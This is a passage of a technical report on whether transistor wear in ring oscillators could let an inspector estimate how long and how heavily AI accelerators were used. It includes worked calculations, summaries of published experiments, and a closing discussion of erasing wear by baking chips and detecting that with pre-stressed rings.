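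Their equipment could detect relative changes as small as 0.009 percent. On a ring that has slowed by 0.2 percent, that limit is 4.5 percent of the slowdown, which becomes an uncertainty of about 18 percent in the estimated hours of use. It is therefore hard to tell how long a cool, lightly stressed chip has been used, even with a very good instrument and a known temperature.

### Two kinds of wear, two unknowns

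A second measurement helps if it depends on time and stress in a different way from the first. Suppose a chip has one ring that ages only by BTI and another from which the inspector can isolate the HCD part, as in *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB*. The inspector compares the chip with a reference chip of the same model that ran for a known time at a known voltage and the same temperature. Let *B* be the chip's BTI shift and *H* its HCD shift, both as multiples of the reference chip's, and let *t* and *V* be its time and voltage in the same terms. Taking logarithms turns the power laws into two linear equations:

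ln *B* = *n*₁ ln *t* + *m*₁ ln *V*

ln *H* = *n*₂ ln *t* + *m*₂ ln *V*.

Eliminating the voltage gives

ln *t* = (*m*₁ ln *H* − *m*₂ ln *B*) / (*m*₁*n*₂ − *m*₂*n*₁).

For a small example, assume time exponents of 0.2 for BTI and 0.5 for HCD, and a voltage exponent of 3 for both. The reference chip ran for 1,000 hours. The inspected chip has 1.442 times its BTI shift and 2.005 times its HCD shift. Since voltage affects both equally, subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

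0.3 ln *t* = ln 2.005 − ln 1.442 = 0.330.

So ln *t* is 1.10, and the chip ran for about 3,000 hours. Substituting this into either equation gives a voltage 5 percent above the reference chip's. An inspector who had only the BTI reading and assumed equal voltages would have estimated 6,200 hours.

This works well because the two mechanisms were assumed to respond very differently to time but identically to voltage. HCD may depend more steeply on voltage than BTI does, so the next table changes only HCD's voltage exponent.

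| HCD's voltage exponent | Error in the hours from a 1% error in the BTI shift |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | About a factor of two |
| 7.5 | No unique answer |

On a graph of ln *t* against ln *V*, each reading is consistent with every point on a straight line, and the point where the two lines cross gives the time and voltage. If the lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error in one reading moves the crossing a long way. They are exactly parallel when both mechanisms have the same ratio of voltage exponent to time exponent, so two mechanisms with quite different exponents can still be useless for separating time from voltage. In the example, the ratio is 15 for BTI, and it is also 15 for HCD when HCD's voltage exponent is 7.5.

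Work by Sengupta and Sapatnekar implies that adding more BTI sensors to a chip would not help an inspector tell a long, mild history from a short, harsh one. They simulated BTI in a ring oscillator and in 12 larger circuits, the biggest with more than 128,000 gates. The ratio between a circuit's slowdown and the ring's did not depend on time, temperature or voltage, so they could convert the ring's reading into the circuit's slowdown with one constant per circuit. A second BTI sensor would therefore fit the same combinations of time, temperature and voltage as the first, as would any others.

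The equations assume that both kinds of wear built up over the same time, but while an accelerator waits for work, BTI continues and HCD largely stops. That makes three unknowns: power-on hours, switching hours and stress. An inspector who knew the power-on hours from other evidence could use the BTI reading to find the stress, and then use the HCD reading to find the switching hours. This seems the most promising way to settle a dispute over whether utilization was 30 or 90 percent, but it is inferred from the equations and would need testing. Chips also run hotter when busy than when idle, so the stress calculated from the BTI reading would be an average over both.

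### imec's test chip

The most direct attempt to separate time from stress comes from imec, a Belgian microelectronics research institute. In 2022, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues described a monitor for this purpose, and a 28-nanometer test chip for studying its parts, in *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*. The proposed monitor has an ordinary ring, a ring that ages only by BTI, and a ring with extra electrical load between its stages. The load increases HCD by increasing the current during each transition. The monitor also has a set of deliberately worn rings to detect baking.

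The test chip holds arrays of 60 pairs of identical rings. Each ring has 51 stages and runs at about 2 billion cycles per second. A gate in the loop can stop the oscillation so that the ring ages only through BTI.

The process is designed for 0.9 volts, but the researchers stressed the rings at 1.8 to 2.4 volts, in steps totaling 3,000 seconds. After each step, they returned the ring to 0.9 volts within 100 microseconds and recorded how its frequency recovered. At 2.4 volts, the running rings ended about 40 percent slower and the stopped ones about 30 percent slower. By comparison, Sobas and Marc's FPGAs slowed by at most about 1 percent in eleven months.

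Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues fitted a power law in time and voltage to these data for each type of ring. They plotted each fit as a map of the expected slowdown at every combination of time and voltage. A measured slowdown corresponds to a curve on each map, and the point where the two curves cross gives the chip's time and voltage. The researchers call this triangulation. It is the two-equation method in graphical form, except that their fits let the time exponent vary with voltage and the voltage exponent vary with time.

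The maps for the two types of ring differed, and the researchers concluded that triangulation was feasible. But they cautioned that the two kinds of wear "may not be orthogonal enough", meaning that they may respond too similarly to give an accurate answer. At the lower stress voltages, the running and stopped rings had very similar time exponents. The running rings also recovered as a pure BTI model predicted after stress at 1.8 volts, but not after stress at 2.4 volts. HCD was thus noticeable mainly at voltages far above a chip's normal operating voltage. The researchers reported no test in which they worked out a time and voltage they had not been told.

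Another weakness is that the maps extrapolate from experiments of up to 3,000 seconds to months or years of use, and from at least 1.8 volts down to normal voltage. Six months is about 5,300 times as long as 3,000 seconds, so an error of only 0.01 in the time exponent would put the predicted shift at six months off by about 9 percent. With an exponent near 0.2, the time of use inferred from the shift would then be off by about half. An inspector would do better with longer experiments under milder conditions, such as those of Sobas and Marc, which lasted more than six months.

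#### A ring built for hot carriers

A second study, *An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* (Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues, 2024), used a new 28-nanometer chip to extend the measurements on ordinary rings down to 1.0 volt. Running and stopped rings again aged to a similar degree. In the middle of the range, the running rings slowed slightly less because their transistors recovered during each off period. HCD became visible only above about 2.1 volts and after more than 100 seconds. The core circuits of a chip in service do not have that voltage available, so the researchers concluded that ordinary rings were poor candidates for the second signal.

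Their replacement, True-HCD, is a ring of 23 inverters with a switch at each connection between stages. While the ring isn't oscillating, the switches let an external voltage drive a steady current through all of its n-type transistors or all of its p-type transistors. This keeps those transistors in the damaging state that an ordinary ring reaches only briefly at each transition. At 0.9 volts, the ring slowed by about 0.2 percent in 3,000 seconds. At 2.4 volts, it slowed by about 95 percent, and its frequency barely recovered when the stress ended.

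This is a much stronger second signal. As with the all-in-one odometer, it would record utilization only if the accelerator stressed the ring when its arithmetic units were busy and at no other time. The wear would also have to remain measurable over months of use. If the slowdown at 0.9 volts continued as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, it would reach about 15 percent after six months of constant stress, which is large but still measurable.

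A dedicated ring may be even more necessary in newer processes. *Microchip Health Monitoring System Using the FLL Circuit* concludes that current transistor technologies are eliminating HCD and electromigration by design, which leaves BTI as the main cause of wear. The FPGA experiment supports this. Sobas and Marc sent signals of different frequencies through their rings during aging, and the rings that carried 1.5 billion cycles per second aged about as much as those that carried 1 million. If switching had caused most of the wear, the fastest signals should have caused far more of it. HCD may still occur in such chips, but an ordinary ring near normal voltage is unlikely to show it clearly.

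### Both signals from one ring

Using separate rings for the two mechanisms takes up chip area, and no two rings are exactly alike. *A Ring-Oscillator-based Odometer to Unveil the Actual IC Usage Time* (de los Santos-Prieto, Diaz Fortuny and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that needs only one ring. The mechanisms stress the ring asymmetrically, and the circuit measures the result with a frequency divider whose behavior depends on the duty cycle, the share of each cycle that a signal spends high. From this, the circuit infers how much wear each mechanism caused.

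The FPGA experiment helps explain how a duty cycle can supply a second number. Some of the rings in it consisted of buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, and a single inverter. In such a ring, a rising edge travels all the way round, the inverter flips it, and a falling edge follows. Sobas and Marc could therefore calculate the two travel times from the period *T* and the duty cycle *α*:

falling-edge time = *αT*

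rising-edge time = (1 − *α*)*T*.

Suppose that *T* is 2 nanoseconds and *α* is 50 percent, so each edge takes 1 nanosecond. If *T* later rises to 2.01 nanoseconds and *α* to 50.25 percent, the falling edge takes 1.01 nanoseconds and the rising edge still takes 1.00. Measuring only the frequency would reveal a slowdown of 0.5 percent, but not that all of it came from the falling edge. In the real chips, some falling edges slowed by more than 2 percent although no ring's frequency fell by more than about 1 percent, because under a constant signal one edge slowed while the other became slightly faster.

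If BTI mostly slows one edge and HCD the other, a circuit that measures both frequency and duty cycle can distinguish them. The 2025 odometer presumably relies on an effect like this. Using a single ring would remove errors from mismatch and temperature differences between rings, but it would not change how BTI and HCD respond to time and stress, so the two lines could still be nearly parallel.

### Different histories, same wear

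So far, the calculations have assumed constant conditions, but an accelerator's temperature and voltage keep changing. Engineers deal with this by using an equivalent aging time. When conditions change, they work out how long the new conditions would have needed to produce the wear already present, and continue along the new wear curve from that point. For a power law whose exponent *n* stays the same, the result is a weighted sum of hours:

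shift^(1/*n*) = *s*₁^(1/*n*) *t*₁ + *s*₂^(1/*n*) *t*₂ + …

Here *t*₁ is the time under stress factor *s*₁, and so on. The exponent 1/*n* makes hours under high stress count heavily. With the illustrative constants, an hour at 80 °C counts as much as 2.7 hours at 60 °C.

Two hypothetical histories show how this affects the dispute between the operator and the inspector. Over six months, or 4,380 hours, one accelerator computes for 3,940 hours at 60 °C and another for 1,310 hours at 82 °C. Both are off the rest of the time. At equal voltage, and ignoring recovery, they end with practically the same BTI shift. Even a perfect BTI reading would therefore be equally consistent with 90 percent utilization in a cool hall and 30 percent in a hot one.

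The sum also doesn't show when the wear happened. A thousand hot hours followed by a thousand cool ones give the same total as the reverse, and a single continuous run gives the same total as many short ones. In a real chip, recovery would leave some trace of the order, since recent wear has had less time to fade, but that trace is also fading by the time of the inspection.

*Aging-Induced Failure Prognosis via Digital Sensors* (Anik, Reefat and colleagues, 2023) reports the same ambiguity in simulation. The sensor is a chain of inverters, and its reading shows how far along the chain a signal gets in one clock cycle. Different pairs of voltage and temperature can produce the same reading. Aging also changes it. At 1.0 volt and 85 °C, the reading was 53 when the sensor was new and 38 after seven years at 1.2 volts and 100 °C. The researchers simulated the sensor under three stress histories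 and concluded that it could indicate the cumulative effect of the stresses, but not the stresses themselves.

To correct for present conditions, Anik and colleagues added two copies of the sensor that are switched on only for readings, one of them at a voltage 0.2 volts lower. A neural network uses the three readings to predict the future wear of the sensor that is always on. The researchers count it as an advantage that their method doesn't need a stored history. Cumulative wear is enough for their goal of predicting when a chip will fail, but an inspector wants the history itself.

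Measuring two mechanisms reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. Suppose a chip runs for 2,000 hours at normal voltage and 500 hours at 10 percent above it. With the exponents from the small example, this causes as much BTI wear as 4,090 hours at normal voltage, and as much HCD wear as 2,890 hours. An inspector who solved the two equations assuming constant voltage would get about 2,290 hours at 4 percent above normal. The true total is 2,500 hours, so the estimate would be about 8 percent too low even if the readings and constants were exact.

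### What stored records would add

A record of temperature and voltage would supply the weights in the sum. Huang, Anik and colleagues, in *Real-Time IC Aging Prediction via On-Chip Sensors*, designed circuits to collect part of such a record. A small ring oscillator measures temperature and is powered only during readings, so it hardly ages. A tree of adders counts how many of a circuit's inputs are 1 in each clock cycle, because the input values determine which transistors are under stress. The researchers divided the record into intervals of roughly constant conditions and used equivalent aging time to carry the wear from one interval to the next. They trained and evaluated the method on simulations of eight years of aging in five standard test circuits, modeled in a 45-nanometer process.

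Huang and colleagues wanted to calculate wear from a known history. An inspector could reverse the calculation to estimate hours of use from measured wear. With a trustworthy record of temperature and voltage, the main unknown would be how many hours the chip was active. The record would be small, because one 10-bit temperature reading an hour for six months takes up about 5.5 kilobytes. If the temperatures were accurate to 1 degree, the error they contribute to the estimated hours would fall to about 5 percent with the illustrative constants, or 10 percent with the constants for the 16-nanometer FPGAs. Hourly readings might be too sparse for an accelerator whose load changes every few seconds, so it would be better for the chip to store the total time it spent in each range of temperature and voltage.

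Such a temperature record would itself be evidence of use, because an accelerator normally runs hotter when it is computing. An inspector who trusted the record might work out the busy hours from it and have little need for the odometer. The wear measurement is more useful when the inspector doubts the record, because the temperatures in a false record would still have to be consistent with the measured shift.

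A single BTI reading is a weak check on an operator's usage record. An operator who ran a chip for 3,940 hours at 60 °C could falsely record 1,310 hours at 82 °C, and the BTI shift would fit that record. An HCD reading could expose the forgery. If HCD depended little on temperature and grew with the square root of hours of use, the chip would show 73 percent more HCD than 1,310 hours would produce.

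## How precisely accelerator use could be estimated

Engineers usually study aging by heating chips or raising their voltage, so that a measurable change appears within hours or weeks. An accelerator in a data center ages over years at its normal voltage. Few researchers have measured chips under such conditions, and most of the changes they found were smaller than 1 percent. To estimate use, an inspector would have to separate changes of this size from everything else that affects a chip's speed.

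### Chips measured in service

*Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski et al., 2024) reports what seems to be the largest field study, on 298 FPGAs at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The chips came from a 40-nanometer process, had been in service for seven years and all ran the same firmware. During two maintenance shutdowns six months apart, the researchers loaded 100 ring oscillators into every chip and measured each ring 100 times. Between the shutdowns, the median ring slowed by 0.0496 percent. They also placed eight rings in each chip alongside its normal application and read them every two hours for 280 days, during which the median slowing was 0.064 percent.

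These figures agree with IBM's expectation for its own processors, although they look much smaller. In *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (2012), Lu and Jenkins expect BTI to change a transistor's drive current by a few percent over five to ten years, and a ring slows by roughly as much as its current falls. But the FPGAs were old, and most BTI comes early. If their wear had followed a power law with *n* = 0.2 from the start, six months in the eighth year would account for only 1.4 percent of the total shift. A slowing of 0.05 percent in those months would then imply a total slowing of about 3.6 percent, or 2.9 percent with *n* = 0.25.

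Lanzieri and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the slowing. Predictions 60 days ahead missed by about 0.002 percent of the frequency for one ring, on which they had tuned the forecasting model, but the median error across all the rings was 0.0096 percent. At the average rate, a ring slows by only about 0.014 percent in 60 days, so the median error was about 70 percent of the change. Adding temperature and voltage readings to the models made the predictions worse.

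Chips with the same firmware aged by different amounts. The median ring slowed in every chip, but in some chips it slowed by about 0.10 percent, twice the typical amount. On chips this old, new wear is nearly proportional to hours of use. An inspector with no other information would therefore conclude that these chips had run twice as long as the others.

The researchers also mapped where the chips had slowed. The slowing was greatest near the circuits that exchange data with external memory, and it was also pronounced in a region containing most of the computing logic. Busy circuits seem to wear faster in ordinary service, although the map can't show whether the switching or the resulting heat was responsible.

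#### IBM's servers

Lu and Jenkins built five pairs of stressed and protected rings into each processor chip of IBM's z196 servers, which read them once a week. Small changes in supply voltage moved each ring's count by about 0.6 percent between readings. The ratio of the two counts in a pair varied by only 0.015 percent, so reading the rings is unlikely to be the main source of error.

Their results from two customers' servers show that differences in operating conditions are a larger problem. Over 500 days, one server aged visibly faster than the other. Its supply voltage was about 80 millivolts higher, and it ran about 13 degrees hotter because it was cooled differently. With the illustrative BTI constants used earlier and an assumed supply of about 1 volt, these differences would make the shift about 46 percent larger. An inspector who thought both servers had run under the same conditions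 would conclude that the faster-aging one had run six to seven times as long as the other.

The wear on that server fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.174, but Lu and Jenkins warn that quite different constants could fit equally well, because they didn't know how much the chips had aged before the first reading. Manufacturers commonly run new chips hot for a while to expose early failures, a procedure called burn-in, so an accelerator may already have some wear when it leaves the factory.

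#### Measurements on a 7-nanometer chip

In 2023, Kobayashi and colleagues published long-term BTI measurements on ring oscillators made with a 7-nanometer process, which is closer to the processes used for current accelerators than those used for the FPGAs or the IBM servers. According to Lanzieri and colleagues, the experiment compared several sensor designs over 144 days and led to a simulation model of BTI. A later paper from the same group, *A Model for Reproducing the Increase in Ring-Oscillator Frequency Dispersion* (Kishita, Kishida and Kobayashi, 2026), says that the rings slowed but the chip had too few of them for statistical conclusions.

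To get better statistics, Kishita and colleagues put 840 rings of each type on a 65-nanometer chip and measured them for 300 days at normal voltage but at 125 °C. Between 1,000 seconds and about 116 days, the average ring of the type they analyzed in most detail slowed by 0.55 percent. The time exponents were between 0.24 and 0.27, slightly higher than the 0.2 in the running example.

Individual rings fluctuated far more than their average. After 116 days, a single ring's frequency typically varied by 1.67 percent between neighboring readings, three times the average slowing. Kishita and colleagues suspect random telegraph noise, in which a defect repeatedly traps and releases a charge. If the rings fluctuated independently, averaging 840 of them would reduce this error to about 0.06 percent of the frequency. That is still a tenth of the slowing, which would make the estimated hours wrong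 by about 40 percent. Longer rings should fluctuate less than these 11-stage ones because they average over more transistors, but a useful odometer in an accelerator would still need many rings.

### What 30 and 90 percent would leave behind

In the running example, the operator claims about 1,310 hours of computing per chip, and the inspector suspects 3,940. Suppose the accelerators were new, aged only while computing, and would slow by 3 percent in seven years of continuous use, roughly as the FPGAs seem to have done. With *n* = 0.2, they would have slowed by 1.4 percent if the operator is right and 1.7 percent if the inspector is right. The second slowdown is about 25 percent larger than the first. With IBM's reading noise, the inspector could detect that difference from a single chip if everything else were known.

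BTI in an idle chip reduces this contrast. Suppose the chip's voltage and temperature never change, and that idling always leaves the same half of the p-type transistors on. While the chip computes, every transistor is on half the time. At 30 percent utilization, the transistors that idling leaves on would be on for 85 percent of the six months, and the others for 15 percent. At 90 percent utilization, the figures would be 55 and 45 percent. Under Babu and colleagues' rule, wear grows with the share of time a transistor is on. The average shift would then be only 7 percent larger at 90 percent utilization than at 30 percent, and the shift in the transistors that idling leaves on would be 14 percent smaller. An inspector who measured a path through those transistors could mistake the busier chip for the less busy one.

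Heat has the opposite effect. At a constant temperature, a ring that stays on whether or not the chip is computing would have the same BTI shift at either utilization. But if the chip ran at 75 °C when busy and 45 °C when idle, the shift would be 16 percent larger at 90 percent utilization. Much of the BTI evidence about utilization would therefore come from temperature, which also depends on the cooling system.

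HCD could widen the contrast because it builds up as transistors switch. The most relevant estimate comes from a simulation by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*. They modeled a 256-by-256 grid of multiplying circuits, a kind of arithmetic unit found in many AI accelerators, in a 14-nanometer FinFET process, using signal patterns from a neural network running inference. After ten years at a constant 0.90 volts, BTI had raised the threshold voltage of p-type transistors by 54.9 millivolts, and HCD had raised it by another 18.2 millivolts. The threshold voltage of n-type transistors had shifted by 46.1 millivolts, all from HCD, because the model ignored n-type BTI as insignificant. *A Survey of Aging Monitors and Reconfiguration Techniques* (2020) provides some support for that choice, citing a FinFET measurement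 in which n-type BTI was a tenth of p-type BTI.

HCD plays a much larger role in the simulation than in the measurements by Sobas and Marc and by imec, where ordinary rings at normal voltage showed little of it. Differences between the circuits may partly explain this. Lu and Jenkins say that HCD was minimal in their rings because each inverter drove only one other inverter, which made the transitions very short. Arithmetic circuits often drive more wiring and more gates, so they may spend longer in the transitions that cause HCD. Nobody seems to have checked this on a real accelerator.

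Scaling the simulated shifts down to six months, with exponents of 0.2 for BTI and 0.5 for HCD, gives a rough estimate for the running example. If BTI continued unchanged during idle time, the combined p-type and n-type shift would be about 15 percent larger at 90 percent utilization. The HCD part alone would be 73 percent larger.

The table compares the estimates, all for new chips after six months. The ring in the fourth and fifth rows stays under stress the whole time.

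| What the inspector measures | Shift at 90% utilization compared with 30% |
|---|---|
| BTI, if the chip ages only while computing | 25% larger |
| BTI at constant temperature, average transistor | 7% larger |
| BTI at constant temperature, transistors that idling leaves on | 14% smaller |
| BTI in the ring, 75 °C busy and 45 °C idle | 16% larger |
| BTI in the ring, 50 °C busy and 35 °C idle | 10% larger |
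| BTI and HCD together, scaled from the simulated AI array | 15% larger |
| HCD alone, exponent 0.5 | 73% larger |

### Older chips

All these differences are smaller on chips that have already been used for years. After the equivalent of two years of continuous use, another six months adds only about 4.6 percent to the BTI shift. If wear depended on computing hours, the operator's account would add 1.4 percent and the inspector's 4.1 percent. The two totals would differ by 2.6 percent, compared with 25 percent on a new chip.

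If the ring slows by 3 percent in seven years, that difference is about 0.06 percent of its frequency. This is about three times the random error in comparing two readings, if each has IBM's noise of 0.015 percent. Recovery is harder to deal with. In the experiments by Guin and colleagues, one memory chip lost about 16 percent of its shift after a day without power, six times the difference between the two accounts. The inspector would have to make sure that the chips had been off for the same length of time before each reading.

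HCD loses less sensitivity. With an exponent of 0.5, the totals on the two-year-old chip would differ by almost 7 percent, and little of that difference would disappear while the chip was off. An inspection agreement that had to cover existing accelerators would therefore benefit most from an HCD sensor, but sensors can only be added to new designs.

### One chip and a thousand chips

The inspector has 10,000 accelerators to examine and can average the measurements from many of them. If the measured shift of each chip has a random error of 15 percent and these errors are independent, the average over *N* chips has a random error of 15/√*N* percent, or about 0.5 percent for 1,000 chips.

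Errors that all the chips share don't shrink. If the inspector's assumed temperature is 5 degrees too low for the entire hall, the expected shift is about 5 percent too small for every chip. The total error, combining random error *r* and shared error *b*, is

error = √(*r*²/*N* + *b*²).

With *r* at 15 percent and *b* at 5 percent, the result is:

| Chips measured | Random error in average shift | Total error in average shift | Approximate error in hours (*n* = 0.2) |
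|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 6.9% | 34% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 5.2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 25% |

Measuring more than about 100 chips therefore hardly improves the average. With a total error of 5 percent in the shift, it would be possible to identify a 25 percent contrast but not a 7 percent one. The shared error could be larger, because with the activation energy that Sobas and Marc measured on 16-nanometer FPGAs, a temperature difference of 5 degrees would change the shift by 13 percent.

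The estimate also depends on how the inspector averages the readings. Because hours vary as the fifth power of the shift, a reading that is too high raises the estimated hours more than a reading that is too low by the same amount reduces them. With a random error of 15 percent, converting each chip's shift into hours and then averaging would overstate use by about 23 percent. Averaging the shifts first avoids this if the chips had the same workload, but would understate the total if some chips had done much more work than others. To handle both cases, the inspector would have to know the size of the random error and fit the whole distribution of readings.

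The random error changes as a chip ages. Igarashi, Uchida and colleagues (2021) measured rings on 7-nanometer, 16/14-nanometer and 28-nanometer chips and found that the random spread of the BTI shift grows with the square root of its average. A shift four times as large would have twice the spread, and so half the relative error. The effect of utilization is clearest in new chips, but the random variation in their wear is also largest relative to the average.

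### Voltage, cooling and production batches

Voltage is one possible source of shared error, because accelerators change their supply voltage and clock speed to save power or stay below a temperature limit. With the illustrative constants, a chip that computed for 3,940 hours at 0.74 volts would have about the same BTI shift as one that computed for 1,310 hours at 0.80 volts. An operator could run chips at the lower voltage to save electricity. The lower voltage would probably also require a slower clock, so the chip would do less computing per hour. HCD would partly account for this because a slower clock produces fewer transitions, which would be useful under an agreement that limits the number of operations in a training run.

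Chips may also raise their voltage as they age. In the scheme that Xie and colleagues simulated, a controller adds 10 millivolts whenever worn circuits become too slow for the clock. Over ten years, the supply rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts, and the shift in p-type transistors reached 105 millivolts, compared with 73 at a constant 0.90 volts. An inspector who assumed the voltage had stayed constant would overestimate the hours of use by a factor of about six. But the voltage setting would also be a rough measure of wear, with 12 steps in ten years. The inspector could read it without an odometer if the firmware reported it truthfully.

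Temperature is hard to estimate even with full access to a chip's design. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Aging Becoming Key Factor In Data Center Economics*, Dan Lee of the design-software company Cadence warns that engineers may assume a chip runs at 22 °C when it spends most of its time at 35 or 40 °C. With the illustrative constants, that mistake would make the estimated hours two to three times too high. The article adds that stresses can vary greatly between servers in a rack, and even between chips in one server.

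Temperatures also vary within a chip. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (2026) finds that realistic temperature differences across a chip can substantially amplify uneven aging. A single temperature sensor might therefore be a poor guide to the wear of a ring oscillator elsewhere on the chip.

Liquid cooling would probably reduce the differences between chips, which would make the temperature correction more reliable, but it would also keep busy chips closer to the temperature of idle ones. In the example of the constantly stressed ring, cooling the busy chip to 50 °C and the idle one to 35 °C reduced the contrast from 16 to 10 percent. Switching from air to liquid cooling between visits would also change the rate of wear, so the inspector would need the date of the switch and the temperatures before and after it.

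Differences between production batches add further error. When Lanzieri and colleagues compared a replacement board with the original, its rings differed by 11.24 percent, more than 200 times the usual six-month slowing. A baseline reading removes this fixed difference but not differences in how quickly chips age. Manufacturers may add to the differences in aging. IBM tuned the supply voltage of each z196 chip to compensate for manufacturing variation, so two chips with the same workload could age at different rates.

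If all chips from one batch aged 5 percent more than expected, measuring more chips from that batch would not correct the error. Averaging across five batches with independent errors of 5 percent would reduce it to about 2 percent. It would be better to run a few dozen chips from each batch under a known workload in the same hall and compare the disputed chips with them. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the wear formula, but both sides would have to trust the comparison chips.

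### Answers to the four questions

The answers below assume that the inspector has a baseline reading and a way to measure wear at both visits. Accelerators now in service may have neither.

Wear could show with high confidence that a new accelerator had been used, if it had run for at least a month. If burn-in had left as much wear as a month of normal use, on a chip that slows by 3 percent in seven years, one further day of use would slow a ring oscillator by about 0.008 percent, a week by 0.05 percent and a month by 0.18 percent. With IBM's noise, the random error in the difference between two readings would be about 0.02 percent, so a day of use would be undetectable, a week borderline and a month clear. On a chip with two years of wear, another month would add only about 0.02 percent, so confidence would be low for short periods of use. A retired chip that had stayed off should have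 recovered slightly and become faster, so any slowing would be more suspicious.

An inspector could estimate power-on hours with moderate confidence if they had trustworthy voltage and temperature records and could measure at least 100 chips. For new chips, it seems possible to keep the error to around 25 percent, which is accurate enough to distinguish two months under voltage from six. Without the records, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of several, as the comparison of IBM's two servers suggests. Even an accurate count of hours would not settle the question in the running example if the chips had been on the whole time.

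In the dispute over whether utilization was 30 or 90 percent, an inspector could have only low confidence in evidence from accelerators without a dedicated sensor. Heavier use could leave either more or less BTI, depending on which transistors the inspector measured and how the chip behaved when idle. A sensor that isolated HCD and was stressed only while the arithmetic units worked could raise confidence to moderate, at least for new chips. The 73 percent difference in HCD between 30 and 90 percent utilization would be large compared with most of the expected errors, but nobody has demonstrated such a sensor in an accelerator. Even this sensor would struggle to distinguish 30 from 40 percent utilization, because HCD would differ by only 15 percent. BTI would differ by at most 6 percent.

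Wear could identify training only with very low confidence. Babu and colleagues say that training a large model often takes hundreds of GPU-years. If a run took 300 GPU-years, the 10,000 accelerators in the example could finish it in 11 days. On chips with two years of wear, 11 days of training would slow a ring by about 0.007 percent, a third of the random error in comparing two readings. Averaging over many chips could reduce the random error, but a slight change in the hall's temperature over the six months could have the same effect as the training run.

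Wear couldn't show when such a run took place either. Two readings can show only that the wear was added between two visits, and more frequent visits leave less new wear to measure each time. Recovery doesn't solve this, because a short run just before the inspection can leave the same shift as a longer one months earlier. If recovery continued at the pace that Guin and colleagues' memory chips suggest, a chip off for five months would have lost roughly 15 percent more of its remaining shift than one off for a day. An inspector who overlooked this would estimate less than half as many hours for the earlier run as for an equally long recent one.

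Training also stresses the arithmetic units much as other heavy work does. In the inference workload that Xie and colleagues simulated, most transistors along a slow signal path were on 40 to 60 percent of the time. Training involves the same kinds of multiplication and addition, so it would probably produce similar values. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the share of time under stress, together with voltage, to estimate aging. Two workloads with the same share of time under stress, voltage and temperature should cause the same BTI.

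The location of wear might offer a faint clue to the type of workload, since the busy areas stood out in the FPGA study. Generating text with a finished model often keeps an accelerator's memory connections busier than its arithmetic units, while training usually uses the arithmetic units heavily. An inspector with sensors in both places could compare the wear. But many scientific simulations also use the arithmetic units heavily, as does inference on long inputs. An operator who alternated training with ordinary text generation would leave a mixture that matched neither pattern.

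## Erasing wear and adding it on purpose

An operator who uses accelerators in secret might try to falsify the evidence of wear. Heating the chips afterwards can remove some of it. Aging them before the baseline reading makes later use harder to detect, because a worn chip changes more slowly than a new one. The operator might also age a substitute chip until its wear matches the history declared for another. Most of the experiments concern heating, because dealers who sell used chips as new also have a reason to remove signs of wear.

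### What heat removes

In 2022, Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues at imec tried to anneal the rings they had worn out on their 28-nanometer test chip. They left the chip at room temperature for 36 hours, heated it to 200 °C for 12 hours and then for another 24, and then baked it at 300 °C for 72 hours, in nitrogen to prevent corrosion. The table shows how much of the slowdown remained after each step, as a share, for rings stressed at 2.4 volts. The stopped rings had aged only through BTI.

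| Treatment | Stopped rings | Running rings |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours at 25 °C | 81% | 89% |
| 12 hours at 200 °C | 22% | 25% |
| 24 more hours at 200 °C | 18% | 20% |
| 72 hours at 300 °C | 10% | 3% |

For the first row, the paper's text gives the recovery at room temperature as about 10 percent for the stopped rings and 5 percent for the running ones, roughly half of what its table implies. By either set of figures, waiting removed little of the wear and strong heating removed nearly all of it. Temperature mattered much more than time, since the second period at 200 °C was twice as long as the first and had little further effect.

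Rings stressed at only 1.8 volts recovered almost completely in an oven at 200 °C, and afterward ran slightly faster than when they were new. In an accelerator, a ring running faster than its factory baseline would be suspicious, because ordinary use slows rings and rest can only undo existing wear, such as that from burn-in.

An operator could hide much of a chip's use with a less complete recovery. The BTI shift from 3,940 hours of computing is only 25 percent larger than the shift from 1,310, so removing a fifth of the larger shift would make 3,940 hours look like 1,310. If a bake removed three-quarters of that shift, the inspector's formula would give about 4 hours. According to the table, the stopped rings lost almost a fifth of their slowdown just by resting for 36 hours, so an inspector has to correct for ordinary recovery even when nobody has tampered with the chip.

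These percentages may not apply to an accelerator. Months of stress give slow defects time to capture charges that are hard to remove, and 3,000 seconds would not. But an accelerator's normal voltage does less lasting damage than 2.4 volts.

### A ring worn out at the factory

The same paper proposes a defense. Besides the rings that record use, the chip contains rings that the manufacturer has deliberately worn by a known amount. These pre-stressed rings stay off except during readings, so their wear can only fade. In normal service, the rings that record use slow down while the pre-stressed rings gradually speed up, but heat makes both sets faster.

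Suppose a ring that records use has slowed by 1.7 percent after 3,940 hours, and a pre-stressed ring was 24 percent slower than new at the baseline reading. If 12 hours at 200 °C had the same effect as in imec's experiment, the first ring would end up about 0.4 percent slower than new and the second about 6 percent slower. The first reading alone would fit a chip that had run for a few hours. But at ordinary temperatures, the pre-stressed ring should not recover that far within the life of the chip. No legitimate history produces both readings, so the inspector can conclude that somebody heated the chip.

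The pair does not show how much use the heat has erased. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues hoped to infer the temperature and duration of the heating from how fast BTI and HCD each recover. In the experiment, the stopped rings recovered more at room temperature and the running ones more at 300 °C, but the differences were small. An agreement would therefore probably have to treat unexplained heating as a violation in itself, or at least as grounds for a closer investigation.

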